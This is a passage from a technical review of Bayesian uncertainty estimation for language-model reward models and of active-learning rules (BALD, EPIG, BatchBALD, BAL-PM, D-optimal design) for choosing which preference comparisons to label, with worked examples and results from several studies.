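| Ensemble of ten | −2.54 | −1.80 | −0.74 | −0.36 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | −2.06 | −1.87 | −0.99 | −0.36 |
| ScalaBL | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
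| BLoB | −0.72 | −0.61 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Laplace | −0.65 | −0.61 | −0.47 | −0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.52 | −0.37 |

With 160 examples, every method got more than 70% of the questions right, but only Laplace and temperature scaling had a better log-likelihood than a coin flip, which scores −0.69. With 10,234 examples, all the methods were within 0.05 of one another. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adaptation is most useful with small training sets, and the table supports this for Laplace, BLoB and ScalaBL. The ensemble helped much less, probably because averaging ten overconfident models that make similar mistakes still gives an overconfident prediction.

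The methods also differ in how much time and memory they need. Methods that draw samples are slow because they run the network ten times per prediction, one sample after another, but they need no more memory than a single adapter. Laplace uses a lot of memory, and it was still slower than ordinary fine-tuning even though it doesn't run the network for each sample.

### Temperature scaling as a rival

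Temperature scaling is a non-Bayesian method that only divides every reward difference by one constant, $T$, fitted to held-out labels. With $T = 2$, a reward difference of 4 gives a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98, and a difference of 1 gives 0.62 instead of 0.73.

In the table, this is the best method with 160 and 640 examples, but it used far more labels than the others. Winogrande has no validation set, so Samplawski and colleagues made one from 30,164 extra training questions, nearly 200 times as many as the smallest training set. Fitting one constant takes far fewer labels, perhaps a hundred, but holding out a hundred is a real loss when there are only a few hundred comparisons in total. The validation questions also seem to have differed from the test questions, because with 10,234 training examples, scaling made the calibration error slightly worse (5.8% instead of 5.3%).

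Fellaji and colleagues cite earlier work in which temperature scaling fell short when the inputs changed. It did better when Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on elementary science questions and tested it on five subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Temperature scaling had the best log-likelihood of all nine methods on computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and ScalaBL had the best on biology. Calibration still worsened, with an error of 16.9% on physics compared with 3.3% on the original task.

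They also added noise to radiology images and measured the entropy of the wrong answers. At the highest noise level, wrong answers from ordinary fine-tuning still had low entropy. Entropy was much higher with BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace and Training-Free Bayesianization, and temperature scaling was competitive again. A temperature-scaled point estimate has no epistemic term, so a method can pass this test just by being less confident on every input.

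Temperature scaling does not help choose which comparisons to label, because a rule based on the entropy of the prediction selects the same pairs with or without it.

### An active-learning test

Samplawski and colleagues tested how well uncertainty estimates guide the choice of which examples to label. In their task, the model picks which of four formulas produced a plotted curve. They started with 10 labelled examples. In each round, they trained an adapter from scratch, drew 1,000 unlabelled examples at random, and added labels for the 10 with the highest acquisition score. The score was mutual information (BALD) for Bayesian methods and the entropy of the prediction for point estimates.

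All the Bayesian methods except Laplace achieved a better log-likelihood than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization, while BLoB did only about as well as dropout. The order was very different in the Winogrande table, where BLoB was far ahead of the ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization on small training sets. The task is different too, but this result is a reason not to choose a method for active learning by its calibration scores.

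The test doesn't isolate the quality of the queries, however. Each method both selects the examples and learns from them, and the protocol doesn't include a run in which the same method learns from random examples. ScalaBL could have come out ahead because it overfits less. Samplawski and colleagues themselves suspect that its few random quantities act as a useful restraint when data is scarce. Their results with the full 10,000 training examples fit this explanation. There, ScalaBL had the worst log-likelihood of the nine methods, −0.14 compared with −0.09 for ordinary fine-tuning, as one would expect if the same restraint gets in the way once data is plentiful. (Samplawski and several of the same colleagues also invented ScalaBL, so an independent replication would be valuable.)

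Each curve also has only one correct formula, and the labels have practically no noise. A method therefore doesn't face the main difficulty of preference data, which is distinguishing pairs on which people disagree from pairs that the model hasn't learned yet.

### Why Laplace does well in one study and badly in the other

The Laplace approximation led most of *RewardUQ*'s comparisons but was the worst Bayesian method in the active-learning test. Samplawski and colleagues suspected that a poor Hessian caused this, but they didn't test it. In their Winogrande results, Laplace had the best log-likelihood of the Bayesian methods with 160 training examples, so a training set that small isn't enough to cause failure, though the active-learning test started with far fewer examples.

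The two studies also apply the Laplace approximation to different parameters. *RewardUQ* applies it to a linear head, while Samplawski and colleagues apply it to adapters throughout the network, where a Gaussian approximates the posterior less well. This could plausibly explain the difference in results, but neither study tests both versions on the same data.

Comparing different measures on the same runs gives better evidence that the choice of measure matters. With 640 Winogrande examples, Laplace and BLoB had nearly the same log-likelihood, but Laplace's calibration error was 18.9% and BLoB's was 10.8%. The ARC results suggest that Laplace made the model underconfident. On the easier ARC questions, the 8-billion-parameter model with Laplace was right 96.3% of the time but had a calibration error of 35.1%, compared with 2.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so an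 error that large must come from underconfidence, and average confidence was only about 61%. Underconfidence does limited harm to the log-likelihood on a hard task, because it avoids the heavy losses from confident mistakes, but it does great harm on an easy one. The problem was also worse in the larger model. At 600 million parameters, Laplace reduced the calibration error on the same questions from 16.8% to 5.0%.

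*RewardUQ*'s measure penalizes a posterior with the wrong width much less, because the multiplier $\beta$ rescales the intervals. $\beta$ was 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head and 2 for the ensemble of heads. *RewardUQ* also searched over three values of the prior precision $\lambda$, while Samplawski and colleagues copied their settings from the original implementations. Tuning may explain part of the difference, though nobody has tested that either.

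The width of *RewardUQ*'s posterior is hard to justify. *RewardUQ* omits the weights $p(1-p)$ from the Hessian, which makes the posterior too narrow in directions that the comparisons test. As the paper describes the method, it also adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the average training loss, but adds $\lambda$ to a Hessian summed over comparisons. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 62,000 comparisons, the training penalty corresponds to a prior precision of 620, while the Hessian uses 0.01. In a direction that no comparison tests, the posterior standard deviation is then 10 instead of 0.04. The head's high scores are therefore evidence that distance from the training data, measured in the backbone's features, helps to identify unreliable predictions, but not that the Laplace posterior has the right width.

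## Scoring a single comparison by what its label would teach

Active learning needs only a ranking of unlabelled comparisons, so it can succeed even if the posterior's overall width is wrong. The developer starts with a pool of unlabelled comparisons and a few labelled ones, then repeats four steps:

1. fit the reward model and its approximate posterior to the labels so far;
2. score each comparison in the pool with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful its label would be;
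3. ask people to label the comparison with the highest score;
4. add the label to the training set and refit.

The loop ends when the labelling budget runs out. In practice, developers ask for many labels per round because labellers can't wait for a refit after every answer. But choosing a good batch still starts with scoring a single comparison.

Bayesian updating needs no correction for the loop's selection of its own data if each choice depended only on earlier labels, because the reason for the choice then doesn't appear in the likelihood. But the developer needs a separate test set drawn at random, because the queried comparisons are unusual by design.

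### Closeness to 0.5, and variance

Uncertainty sampling picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5:

$$\arg\min_x \left|\bar p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

For a binary label, this is the same as picking the comparison with the highest total entropy. The rule needs only a point estimate, so it takes little compute and is popular.

The rule favors pairs with noisy labels, even when another label would teach the model almost nothing. Suppose people split evenly on a pair, and the model already has 1,000 labels on pairs just like it. With a prior variance of 1, the standard deviation of the reward difference is down to 0.06, and one more label would provide about 0.0005 nats of information. The rule still ranks the pair first because the prediction is still 0.5. A preference dataset contains many pairs of equally good answers, and the rule keeps selecting them.

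Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). They used an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, and choosing the points with the highest entropy did poorly. On many real datasets this rule did as well as their own method. They take this as a sign that those labels were mostly free of noise, but preference labels are noisy.

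An older method, query by committee, counts each posterior sample as a vote for one answer and picks the comparison with the most evenly divided vote. It fails in the same way, because it ignores how far each sample's probability is from 0.5. Two samples that give the same answer probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 divide the vote as evenly as two that give it 0.1 and 0.9.

Another option is to pick the comparison with the highest variance between posterior samples:

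$$\arg\max_x \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\Delta(x)]$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward difference. This rule loses interest in an even pair once the model has enough labels on it. Its weakness is that it also favours pairs whose label is nearly certain, such as the earlier pair with samples at 0.99 and 0.9999.

### BALD: information about the parameters

Scoring a comparison by the information its label is expected to provide removes both weaknesses. Lindley defined such a measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. MacKay applied it to selecting training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). Houlsby and colleagues popularized the version called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

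The measure is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior:

$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid D, x, y]\big]$$

Computed like this, it needs a new posterior for each possible label of each comparison, or 20,000 posteriors for a pool of 10,000. It also needs the entropy of a distribution over thousands of parameters, which is hard to estimate from samples. However, the quantity is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so Houlsby and colleagues computed it from the label's side instead:

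$$\text{BALD}(x) = h(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[h(p_\theta)]$$

This score is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition. It now uses the same posterior for every comparison in the pool, and all of its entropies are of yes-or-no outcomes.

Their model was a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on the reward function $f$ through a covariance $k$ between the rewards of any two items. For preferences, they derived the covariance between the reward differences of two pairs, $(u_1, v_1)$ and $(u_2, v_2)$:

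$$k(u_1,u_2) + k(v_1,v_2) - k(u_1,v_2) - k(v_1,u_2)$$

so errors shared by both answers cancel before the scoring starts. Across eight classification datasets and three preference datasets, BALD was consistently the best or among the best of the methods they compared. It sometimes did badly on the first few labels, perhaps because the model overfitted and picked abnormal queries. They suggest choosing the first few points at random.

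### The Bradley-Terry approximation

The earlier approximation to mutual information for small disagreements shows what BALD rewards in a Bradley-Terry model. It comes from the KL divergence between each sample's prediction $p_\theta$ and the mean prediction $\bar p$, whose average is the mutual information. For two nearby probabilities, that divergence is approximately

$$\frac{(p_\theta - \bar p)^2}{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

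The logistic function has slope $p(1-p)$, so a small deviation of the reward difference from its mean $m$ moves the probability by about $p(1-p)(\Delta - m)$, where $p = \sigma(m)$. Substituting this and averaging over the posterior gives

$$I(Y;\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\Delta]$$

Under the Laplace approximation, one label adds $p(1-p)$ to the precision of a reward difference with variance $s^2$, which divides the variance by $1 + p(1-p)s^2$. The entropy of the Gaussian then falls by $\frac{1}{2}\ln\big(1 + p(1-p)s^2\big)$, which reduces to the formula above when $s^2$ is small.

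Here are three pairs of answers:

| Pair | Mean reward difference | Variance | Probability at the mean | Approximate information (nats) | Information by numerical integration (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.059 | 0.053 |

Pair 1 ranks first by closeness to 0.5, pair 2 by the variance of the reward difference, and pair 3 by information. Pair 3 also ranks first by the variance of the predicted probability, the version of the variance rule that Gleave and Irving tested. That variance is about 0.021 for pair 3, 0.011 for pair 1 and 0.005 for pair 2.

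The approximation is rough for pair 2. A standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 3 covers probabilities from 0.88 to 0.98, over which $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.105 to 0.018, so its value at the mean is a poor summary. The approximation ranks pair 1 above pair 2, but the integration reverses that order, although pair 3 still scores highest. The formula fails when the posterior is very wide. At a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 it gives 12.5 nats, but a yes-or-no label can carry at most 0.69. A developer with a new reward head and a wide prior should therefore compute BALD from samples.

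### Information about the predictions that matter

BALD counts all information about the parameters equally, whether or not anyone will ever need it. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It scores a comparison by how much its label $Y$ would reveal about the label $Y_*$ of another comparison $x_*$, drawn at random from those on which the model will have to work:

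$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(Y; Y_* \mid x, x_*)\big]$$

Suppose a developer wants a reward model for medical answers, but the pool also contains limericks. Four posterior samples make these predictions:

| Comparison | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: two medical answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Candidate: two limericks | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0 |
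| Candidate: two other medical answers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

BALD gives the limericks a much higher score because the samples make conflicting predictions about them. But learning which limerick people prefer would rule out one sample that predicts a preference for the first medical answer and one that predicts a preference for the second, so the target prediction would stay at 0.5. The medical candidate has a low BALD score, but its label is informative about the target. To compute EPIG, we multiply the candidate and target predictions within each sample and average the products across samples. For the medical candidate, the probability that both labels prefer the first answer is 0.33, compared with 0.25 if the labels were independent.

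For small disagreements, the information about one target comparison is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,p_*(1-p_*)\,\mathrm{Cov}_\theta[\Delta,\Delta_*]^2$$

so the covariance between the two reward differences takes over the role of the variance. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) approximates EPIG for a wider class of models.

In an artificial problem with 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did far worse than random choice, while EPIG handled the large pool well. BALD also got worse as the pool grew, even though the points always came from the same distribution as the test data, because a larger pool contains more of the unusual examples that BALD selects. With handwritten digits, EPIG's lead was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and the pool contained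 all ten digits. EPIG stayed ahead even when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool, without knowing which digits mattered.

These were small classification problems, so they don't show that EPIG would reduce the number of labels needed for preference data. But a pool of model-written answers can easily contain outliers such as empty or garbled text. The target comparisons don't need labels, so a developer could use private conversations as targets and pay people to label only public ones. The extra computation is modest because the language model doesn't have to run again. With 20 posterior samples and 100 targets, each candidate takes 2,000 small calculations instead of 20.

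*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea behind EPIG to MacKay's 1992 paper, which called it the mean marginal information gain. According to *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025), EPIG as used there is limited because it doesn't account for what a label would teach about the model's hyperparameters. For a reward model, these include the prior precision, which is uncertain when labels are few.

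### When the posterior is wrong

Unlike uncertainty sampling, the variance, BALD and EPIG depend on the spread of the posterior, so they can fail when that spread is wrong. For example, if the posterior is approximated with independent Gaussians, BALD would not select the most useful comparison in the toy model of length and accuracy.

Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information such errors lose on a medical dataset. They computed the information that each possible query offered by extensive simulation, then checked how much of the maximum they obtained when they chose the query using a posterior that needed less computation. The Laplace approximation lost 42% on average, while expectation propagation, which also fits a Gaussian but by a different procedure, lost only 7.5%. These figures are for Gaussian processes and may be quite different for a reward head, but they show that a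 reasonable-looking Gaussian can lead to poor queries.

A better approximation doesn't help if the model is wrong. MacKay's criteria assume that the model can represent the right hypothesis, and he warned that this "may prove to be their main weakness". Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the model's reward is linear in length. Before any labels arrive, the variance of the reward difference grows with the square of the difference in length, so BALD picks the most unequal pair in the pool, perhaps 100 words against 2,000. People choose the short answer. The model then wrongly predicts that people prefer 100 words to 250, and further queries of the same sort make it more confident in this error. A random selection would have included pairs of ordinary length, and the model would have fitted those better.

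### Finding good answers instead of learning every reward

So far the aim has been to predict preferences well across some range of comparisons. A developer may instead only want a language model to give good answers. Learning which of two terrible answers is worse may be very informative about the reward function, but it helps little in finding the best answer.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, suits this second aim. It draws one sample from the posterior and picks the answer with the highest reward under that sample, so it picks each answer with the posterior probability that the answer is best. Early on, the samples differ and the method tries many answers. As labels accumulate, the samples converge and the method settles on the answers people like.

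A preference label compares two answers, so double Thompson sampling draws a second, independent sample and takes its best answer as the opponent, drawing again if the two answers are the same. Suppose a prompt has four candidate answers, and their posterior probabilities of being the best are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The rule compares the 0.6 and 0.3 answers 71% of the time, the 0.6 and 0.1 answers 22% of the time, and the 0.3 and 0.1 answers 8% of the time. It never queries the fourth answer, however uncertain that answer's exact reward is, whereas BALD might well choose it.

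As with pairs, one posterior sample has to score all the answers to the prompt. Every member of a small ensemble may favour the same answer, so the program needs a limit on draws and a fallback, such as a random opponent. Gleave and Irving used a version of Thompson sampling to choose among ready-made pairs, in which the dataset had already fixed the opponent, so they didn't test this method.

### Getting every preference the right way round

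Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to judging a reward model only by the best answer it finds, because a model that identifies the best of three answers may still misorder the other two. They aim to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, with as few labels as possible. A wide confidence interval is therefore harmless if it lies entirely on one side of zero.

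Their simpler rule scores a pair by how far its interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero:

$$c\,s(x) - |m(x)|$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the estimated reward difference $m$, and $c$ sets the width of the interval. The score combines the two simple rules, since it rises with a large $s$ and with a prediction near 0.5, and $c$ determines which rule dominates. Among the three pairs in the earlier table, the score picks pair 1 if $c$ is below about 3.1, pair 3 if it is between about 3.1 and 8.9, and pair 2 if it is higher. The interval in their theory has $c \approx 7.6$ for 500 distinct pairs and a 5% error rate, so the score picks pair 3, as BALD does.

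For their other algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a bound on the number of labels. They first ask how someone who already knew the true reward differences $\Delta^*$ would divide the labels among the pairs. The best shares $\lambda$ solve

$$\min_{\lambda}\max_x \frac{s_\lambda(x)}{|\Delta^*(x)|}$$

where $s_\lambda$ is the standard deviation that those shares produce. The algorithm approximates this division in rounds, dropping pairs once their order is clear. With high probability, it gets every pair right. Apart from logarithmic factors and some additional terms, the number of labels it needs is proportional to the square of this minimum, and they prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can do better by more than a constant. The constant depends on the largest true reward difference. It is about 2.8 if that difference is 3, and about 51 if it is 6.

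Suppose 100 pairs each test a separate feature, and the true reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Only the last pair needs many labels, but a rule that always queries the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so it requires on the order of $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$. The simpler rule requires on the order of $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

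The theory assumes that the reward is exactly linear in known features, that no pair is an exact tie, and that people can label the same pair repeatedly with independent results. Its confidence bound holds only for comparisons chosen without regard to the labels. The algorithm therefore ends by collecting a new label for every comparison it queried in the main rounds and fitting the final model to these new labels. The simpler rule skips this step, so the general guarantee doesn't apply to it.

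Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, training a linear head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule consistently gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random choice and four other rules. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close, despite the noise in the human labels. They also used the trained heads to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models, used as judges, preferred on average the answers chosen by heads trained with the simpler rule at all three labelling budgets, though some confidence intervals included zero.

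The lead was smaller over D-optimal design, which picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of the Hessian. One comparison multiplies that determinant by $1 + p(1-p)s^2$, so D-optimal design ranks pairs exactly as the approximate BALD score does. Zhao and Jun's formula for this baseline includes the factor $p(1-p)$, which depends on the labels. But they also describe the baseline as ignoring the labels, which would make it a variance rule, so it is unclear whether their method beat BALD or only a variance rule.

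They tested the algorithm with the proven bound only on artificial data, in a modified form. The pool had 100 pairs, of which 40 were close to ties and differed mainly along one shared direction. At about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm produced intervals that excluded zero for more pairs than any other rule did. This is unsurprising, because the measure is close to what the algorithm optimises. Uncertainty sampling did worst because it used its labels on the near-ties, which gave little information about the other directions. The labelling budget averages at least 100 labels per pair.

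Ordering every pair correctly can take far more than a few hundred labels. If the true reward difference is 0.05, people choose the better answer only 51% of the time, and it takes about 6,400 labels on such pairs to put the estimated difference two standard deviations from zero. Yet a reward model that orders them wrongly loses only 0.05 in reward each time it picks the worse answer.

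## Choosing a batch of comparisons without redundancy

Developers buy labels in batches to keep labellers busy. If they simply choose the comparisons with the highest scores, the batch tends to contain many near-copies, because whatever makes a model uncertain about one comparison usually makes it uncertain about similar ones too.

### Three pairs, two of them identical

Suppose the pool holds three pairs of answers, and the second is a copy of the first. Four posterior samples make these predictions:

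| Pair | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | BALD (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Copy of A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

If only two comparisons can be labeled, choosing those with the highest scores selects A and its copy. Their scores add up to 0.74 nats, but the two labels together provide only 0.51 nats because they share much of the same information. Labeling A and B instead provides 0.64 nats, the sum of their scores, because the label on A gives no information about B.

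The second label on A still adds 0.15 nats because labels are noisy, but each further label adds less. The scores of ten labels on A sum to 3.7 nats, but together the labels can't provide more than 0.69 nats, the amount needed to decide between samples 1 and 2 on one side and samples 3 and 4 on the other.

### BatchBALD

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole. Their acquisition function is the mutual information between the parameters and all $b$ labels together:

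$$I(Y_1,\dots,Y_b;\theta) = H(Y_1,\dots,Y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[h(p_{\theta,i})\big]$$

The sum is easy to compute because the labels are independent once the parameters are known. The joint entropy $H(Y_1,\dots,Y_b)$ is harder to compute, since it depends on the probability of every possible combination of labels, and 50 comparisons have about $10^{15}$ combinations. Kirsch and colleagues enumerate the combinations only for the first few items in a batch, then switch to a random sample of 10,000.

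There are also about $10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 comparisons from a pool of 10,000. A greedy search avoids scoring them all by starting with the comparison that has the highest BALD score, then repeatedly adding the one that raises the joint information most. In the example, it would choose A and then B. The resulting batch is guaranteed to have at least 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of the best batch's information, as measured under the approximate posterior. As with the two answers in a pair, the same posterior samples have to score the whole pool, or the calculation won't account for relationships between labels.

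The BatchBALD experiments used images. In one, each handwritten digit appeared three times in the pool with slight noise added, and the program chose ten images at a time. Choosing the images with the highest BALD scores worked worse than choosing at random, but the copies did not cause this problem for BatchBALD. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250. The experiment closest to fine-tuning a language model started from a pretrained image network. The saving was proportionally smaller in that experiment, where BatchBALD needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy and BALD needed 1,330.

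BatchBALD has a further problem with a small ensemble. If the posterior consists of $K$ equally weighted samples, the joint information can't exceed $\ln K$, because the labels can at most identify the right sample. For ten ensemble members, the limit is 2.3 nats. Once the batch gets close to this limit, every remaining comparison appears to add almost nothing, so their ranking is mostly noise. When selecting several hundred comparisons, BatchBALD will reach this point early.

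### Adding randomness instead

BatchBALD is also slow. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) reports that it took an hour and a half to choose 100 images from a pool of 10,000, and over eight hours to choose 500. Choosing the top-scoring images took 0.2 seconds. The images had ten classes, whereas preference labels have two outcomes, which should cut BatchBALD's time to roughly a fifth. To reduce the computation, Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) propose a faster approximation, Large BatchBALD, in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*.

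The stochastic approach drops the joint calculation altogether. Kirsch and colleagues found that today's scores become a poorer guide to tomorrow's as labels come in, especially for the comparisons now at the top. They therefore treat each score as a noisy forecast and draw the batch at random, without replacement, with probabilities that depend on the BALD score $s$:

- PowerBALD uses probabilities proportional to $s^\beta$;
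- SoftmaxBALD uses $e^{\beta s}$;
- a third version uses $r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is the comparison's rank, so only the order of the scores matters.

At $\beta = 0$ all three choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach the top-scoring batch. In code, PowerBALD adds random noise to the logarithm of each score and takes the highest totals, so it is as fast as the shortcut it replaces.

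The value of $\beta$ matters more for SoftmaxBALD than for PowerBALD. A BALD score for a yes-or-no label lies between 0 and 0.69, so at $\beta = 1$ SoftmaxBALD is only twice as likely to draw the most informative comparison possible as one with a score of zero, which PowerBALD never draws.

Neither rule can detect a copy. In the three-pair example, PowerBALD with $\beta = 1$ still picks both A and its copy 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. Randomness works better in a large pool. Suppose 50 of 10,000 comparisons are copies of one another, and each scores three times as high as every other comparison. Taking the 50 highest scores would select only the copies. PowerBALD would pick fewer than one of them on average at $\beta = 1$ and about 13 at $\beta = 4$, but most of the batch would then be lower-scoring comparisons.

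On the repeated digits, PowerBALD and the rank-based version did almost as well as BatchBALD, and better once $\beta$ was tuned. Tuning $\beta$ for a new preference dataset is harder, because it takes several labelling runs and the developer can do only one. An earlier report, *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021), combined random draws with a score based on an evaluation set, so random draws can also be used with rules that target particular predictions.

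### BAL-PM: uncertainty plus coverage of prompts

Melo and colleagues designed a batch rule specifically for preferences, BAL-PM. The reward model is an ensemble of small networks on a frozen backbone. The score of a comparison adds two terms:

$$\text{BALD}(x,y_1,y_2) \;+\; \beta\,\hat H\big(\text{prompts chosen so far, together with } x\big)$$

$\hat H$ is the estimated entropy of the chosen prompts in the backbone's feature space. It is higher when the prompts are more spread out, so this term favours prompts from regions that the labelled data covers thinly. Because the term depends only on the prompts, adding one to the batch makes similar prompts less attractive before anyone labels it.

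The entropy here is that of a cloud of points with thousands of coordinates, whose density nobody knows. Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid modelling the density. If a point's $k$-th nearest neighbour is far away, the density around it must be low, and for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions the entropy is approximately

$$\hat H \approx \text{constant} + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln D_i$$

where $D_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. With a few hundred labelled prompts, these distances are long and the estimate is poor. But the pool contains many more prompts, and measuring distances doesn't require labels. BAL-PM therefore uses the unlabelled pool to set the size of each neighbourhood, and then takes account of how many labelled prompts fall inside it. Of two prompts with equally large neighbourhoods, the one with no labelled prompts nearby scores higher than the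 one with four.

With batches of 320 comparisons, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries. At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, this saves between 27 and 57 hours of labelling for every 1,000 labels that random selection would need. Melo and colleagues estimate that at the current scale of language models, the savings would be hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work. Savings were similar with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

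Plain BALD did no better than random selection on the Reddit test, which is consistent with Gleave and Irving's negative result for ensembles fine-tuned from one model. But redundancy can't fully explain their earlier result, because their program chose each comparison from a fresh random sample of 16.

The batch size makes this evidence less applicable to very small datasets. A developer with a budget of 500 labels would retrain only once, after the first batch of 320, before using up the budget, so the model's uncertainty would have little chance to guide the choice of comparisons.

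Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can favour nonsensical prompts. A string of random characters has no close neighbours, labelled or unlabelled, so the entropy term gives it a high score. BALD is also prone to choosing outliers, so both terms may well favour the same nonsensical prompts. A developer can filter the pool first, but the filter has to distinguish garbled prompts from legitimate but rare ones.

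### How much does the Bayesian term add?

BALD alone gained nothing on the Reddit test, so at least part of the 33% must come from the entropy term. That term requires no preference labels and no posterior, so one could compute it with a point-estimate reward model or without a reward model.

Comparing the full rule with prompt coverage alone would show what BALD contributes. The paper's ablations, which remove parts of the method in turn, are the right kind of evidence, but Melo and colleagues present them only as curves and don't state how many labels the uncertainty term saves. The 33% and 68% are therefore results for BALD and prompt coverage combined, and citing them as the value of Bayesian uncertainty would be a mistake.

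BALD may still add something to the combination even though it failed when used alone. If its batches were poor because they were redundant, removing the redundancy could let its preference for informative comparisons improve the selection. In the three-pair example, a rule that only detected that A and its copy were the same would still need the scores to determine whether B was worth labeling.

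Coverage of prompts is also an imperfect measure of redundancy. A prompt about cooking and a prompt about tax law are far apart, but if the more accurate answer to each is also the longer one, neither comparison can separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for length. A second comparison on the cooking prompt, between a long wrong answer and a short right one, would separate them, but the entropy term counts it as a repeat.

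### Optimal design

Another approach measures redundancy in the differences between answers, which is what a comparison actually tests. It comes from the statistics of experimental design, which asks which measurements to take before taking them. For a linear reward head, the information matrix is the Laplace Hessian from earlier, and the D-optimal rule for single comparisons extends to a batch $C$:

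$$\max_C\ \det\Big(H + \sum_{i \in C} p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top\Big)$$

This is the counterpart of BatchBALD for a Gaussian posterior rather than a set of $K$ samples. Its estimate of information gain is not capped at $\ln K$, and it does not require enumerating combinations of labels.

Take a head with two features, a prior precision of 1 for each weight, no labels yet, and therefore predictions of 0.5. Pair A and its copy differ by 3 units in the first feature, and pair B differs by 2 units in the second. Each pair adds a quarter of its squared difference to one entry on the diagonal:

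| Batch | Information matrix (diagonal) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.25, 1 | 3.25 |
| B | 1, 2 | 2 |
| A and its copy | 5.5, 1 | 5.5 |
| A and B | 3.25, 2 | 6.5 |

A scores higher than B singly, but A and B make the better batch, because their differences point in different directions.

### Active Reward Modeling

*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies D-optimal design to the last layer of a small network with three hidden layers. The network takes language-model embeddings as input and is retrained in full after each batch. One version of the selection rule uses only the new batch, and a "past-aware" version also includes the information from earlier labels.

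They compared eight selection methods, including random choice, closeness to 0.5, the largest predicted reward difference, and BatchBALD. The embeddings came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible comparisons, and selected between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from a subset of 20,000. Existing reward models replaced the labellers. The tests measured how well the trained model ranked 500 answers to each new prompt and how good its top-ranked answer was.

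Both D-optimal rules did better than the others and varied less between runs. They also did better with smaller batches than with larger ones, which was not clearly true of the other methods. Shen and colleagues show these results as curves over five runs and don't state what percentage of labels was saved. The labellers were models, so the results don't show how well the rules work when human labellers disagree.

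BatchBALD's weaker performance here may be due more to the difficulty of large batches than to a flaw in measuring information. Shen and colleagues themselves suggest that treating the earlier layers as fixed makes their rule more robust than a fully Bayesian one, which must also represent uncertainty about those layers.

Finding the best batch exactly is again impossible, and their shortcut gives up some of the protection against copies. It starts from the whole pool and estimates how much the determinant would fall if each comparison were removed. The score of comparison $i$ is proportional to

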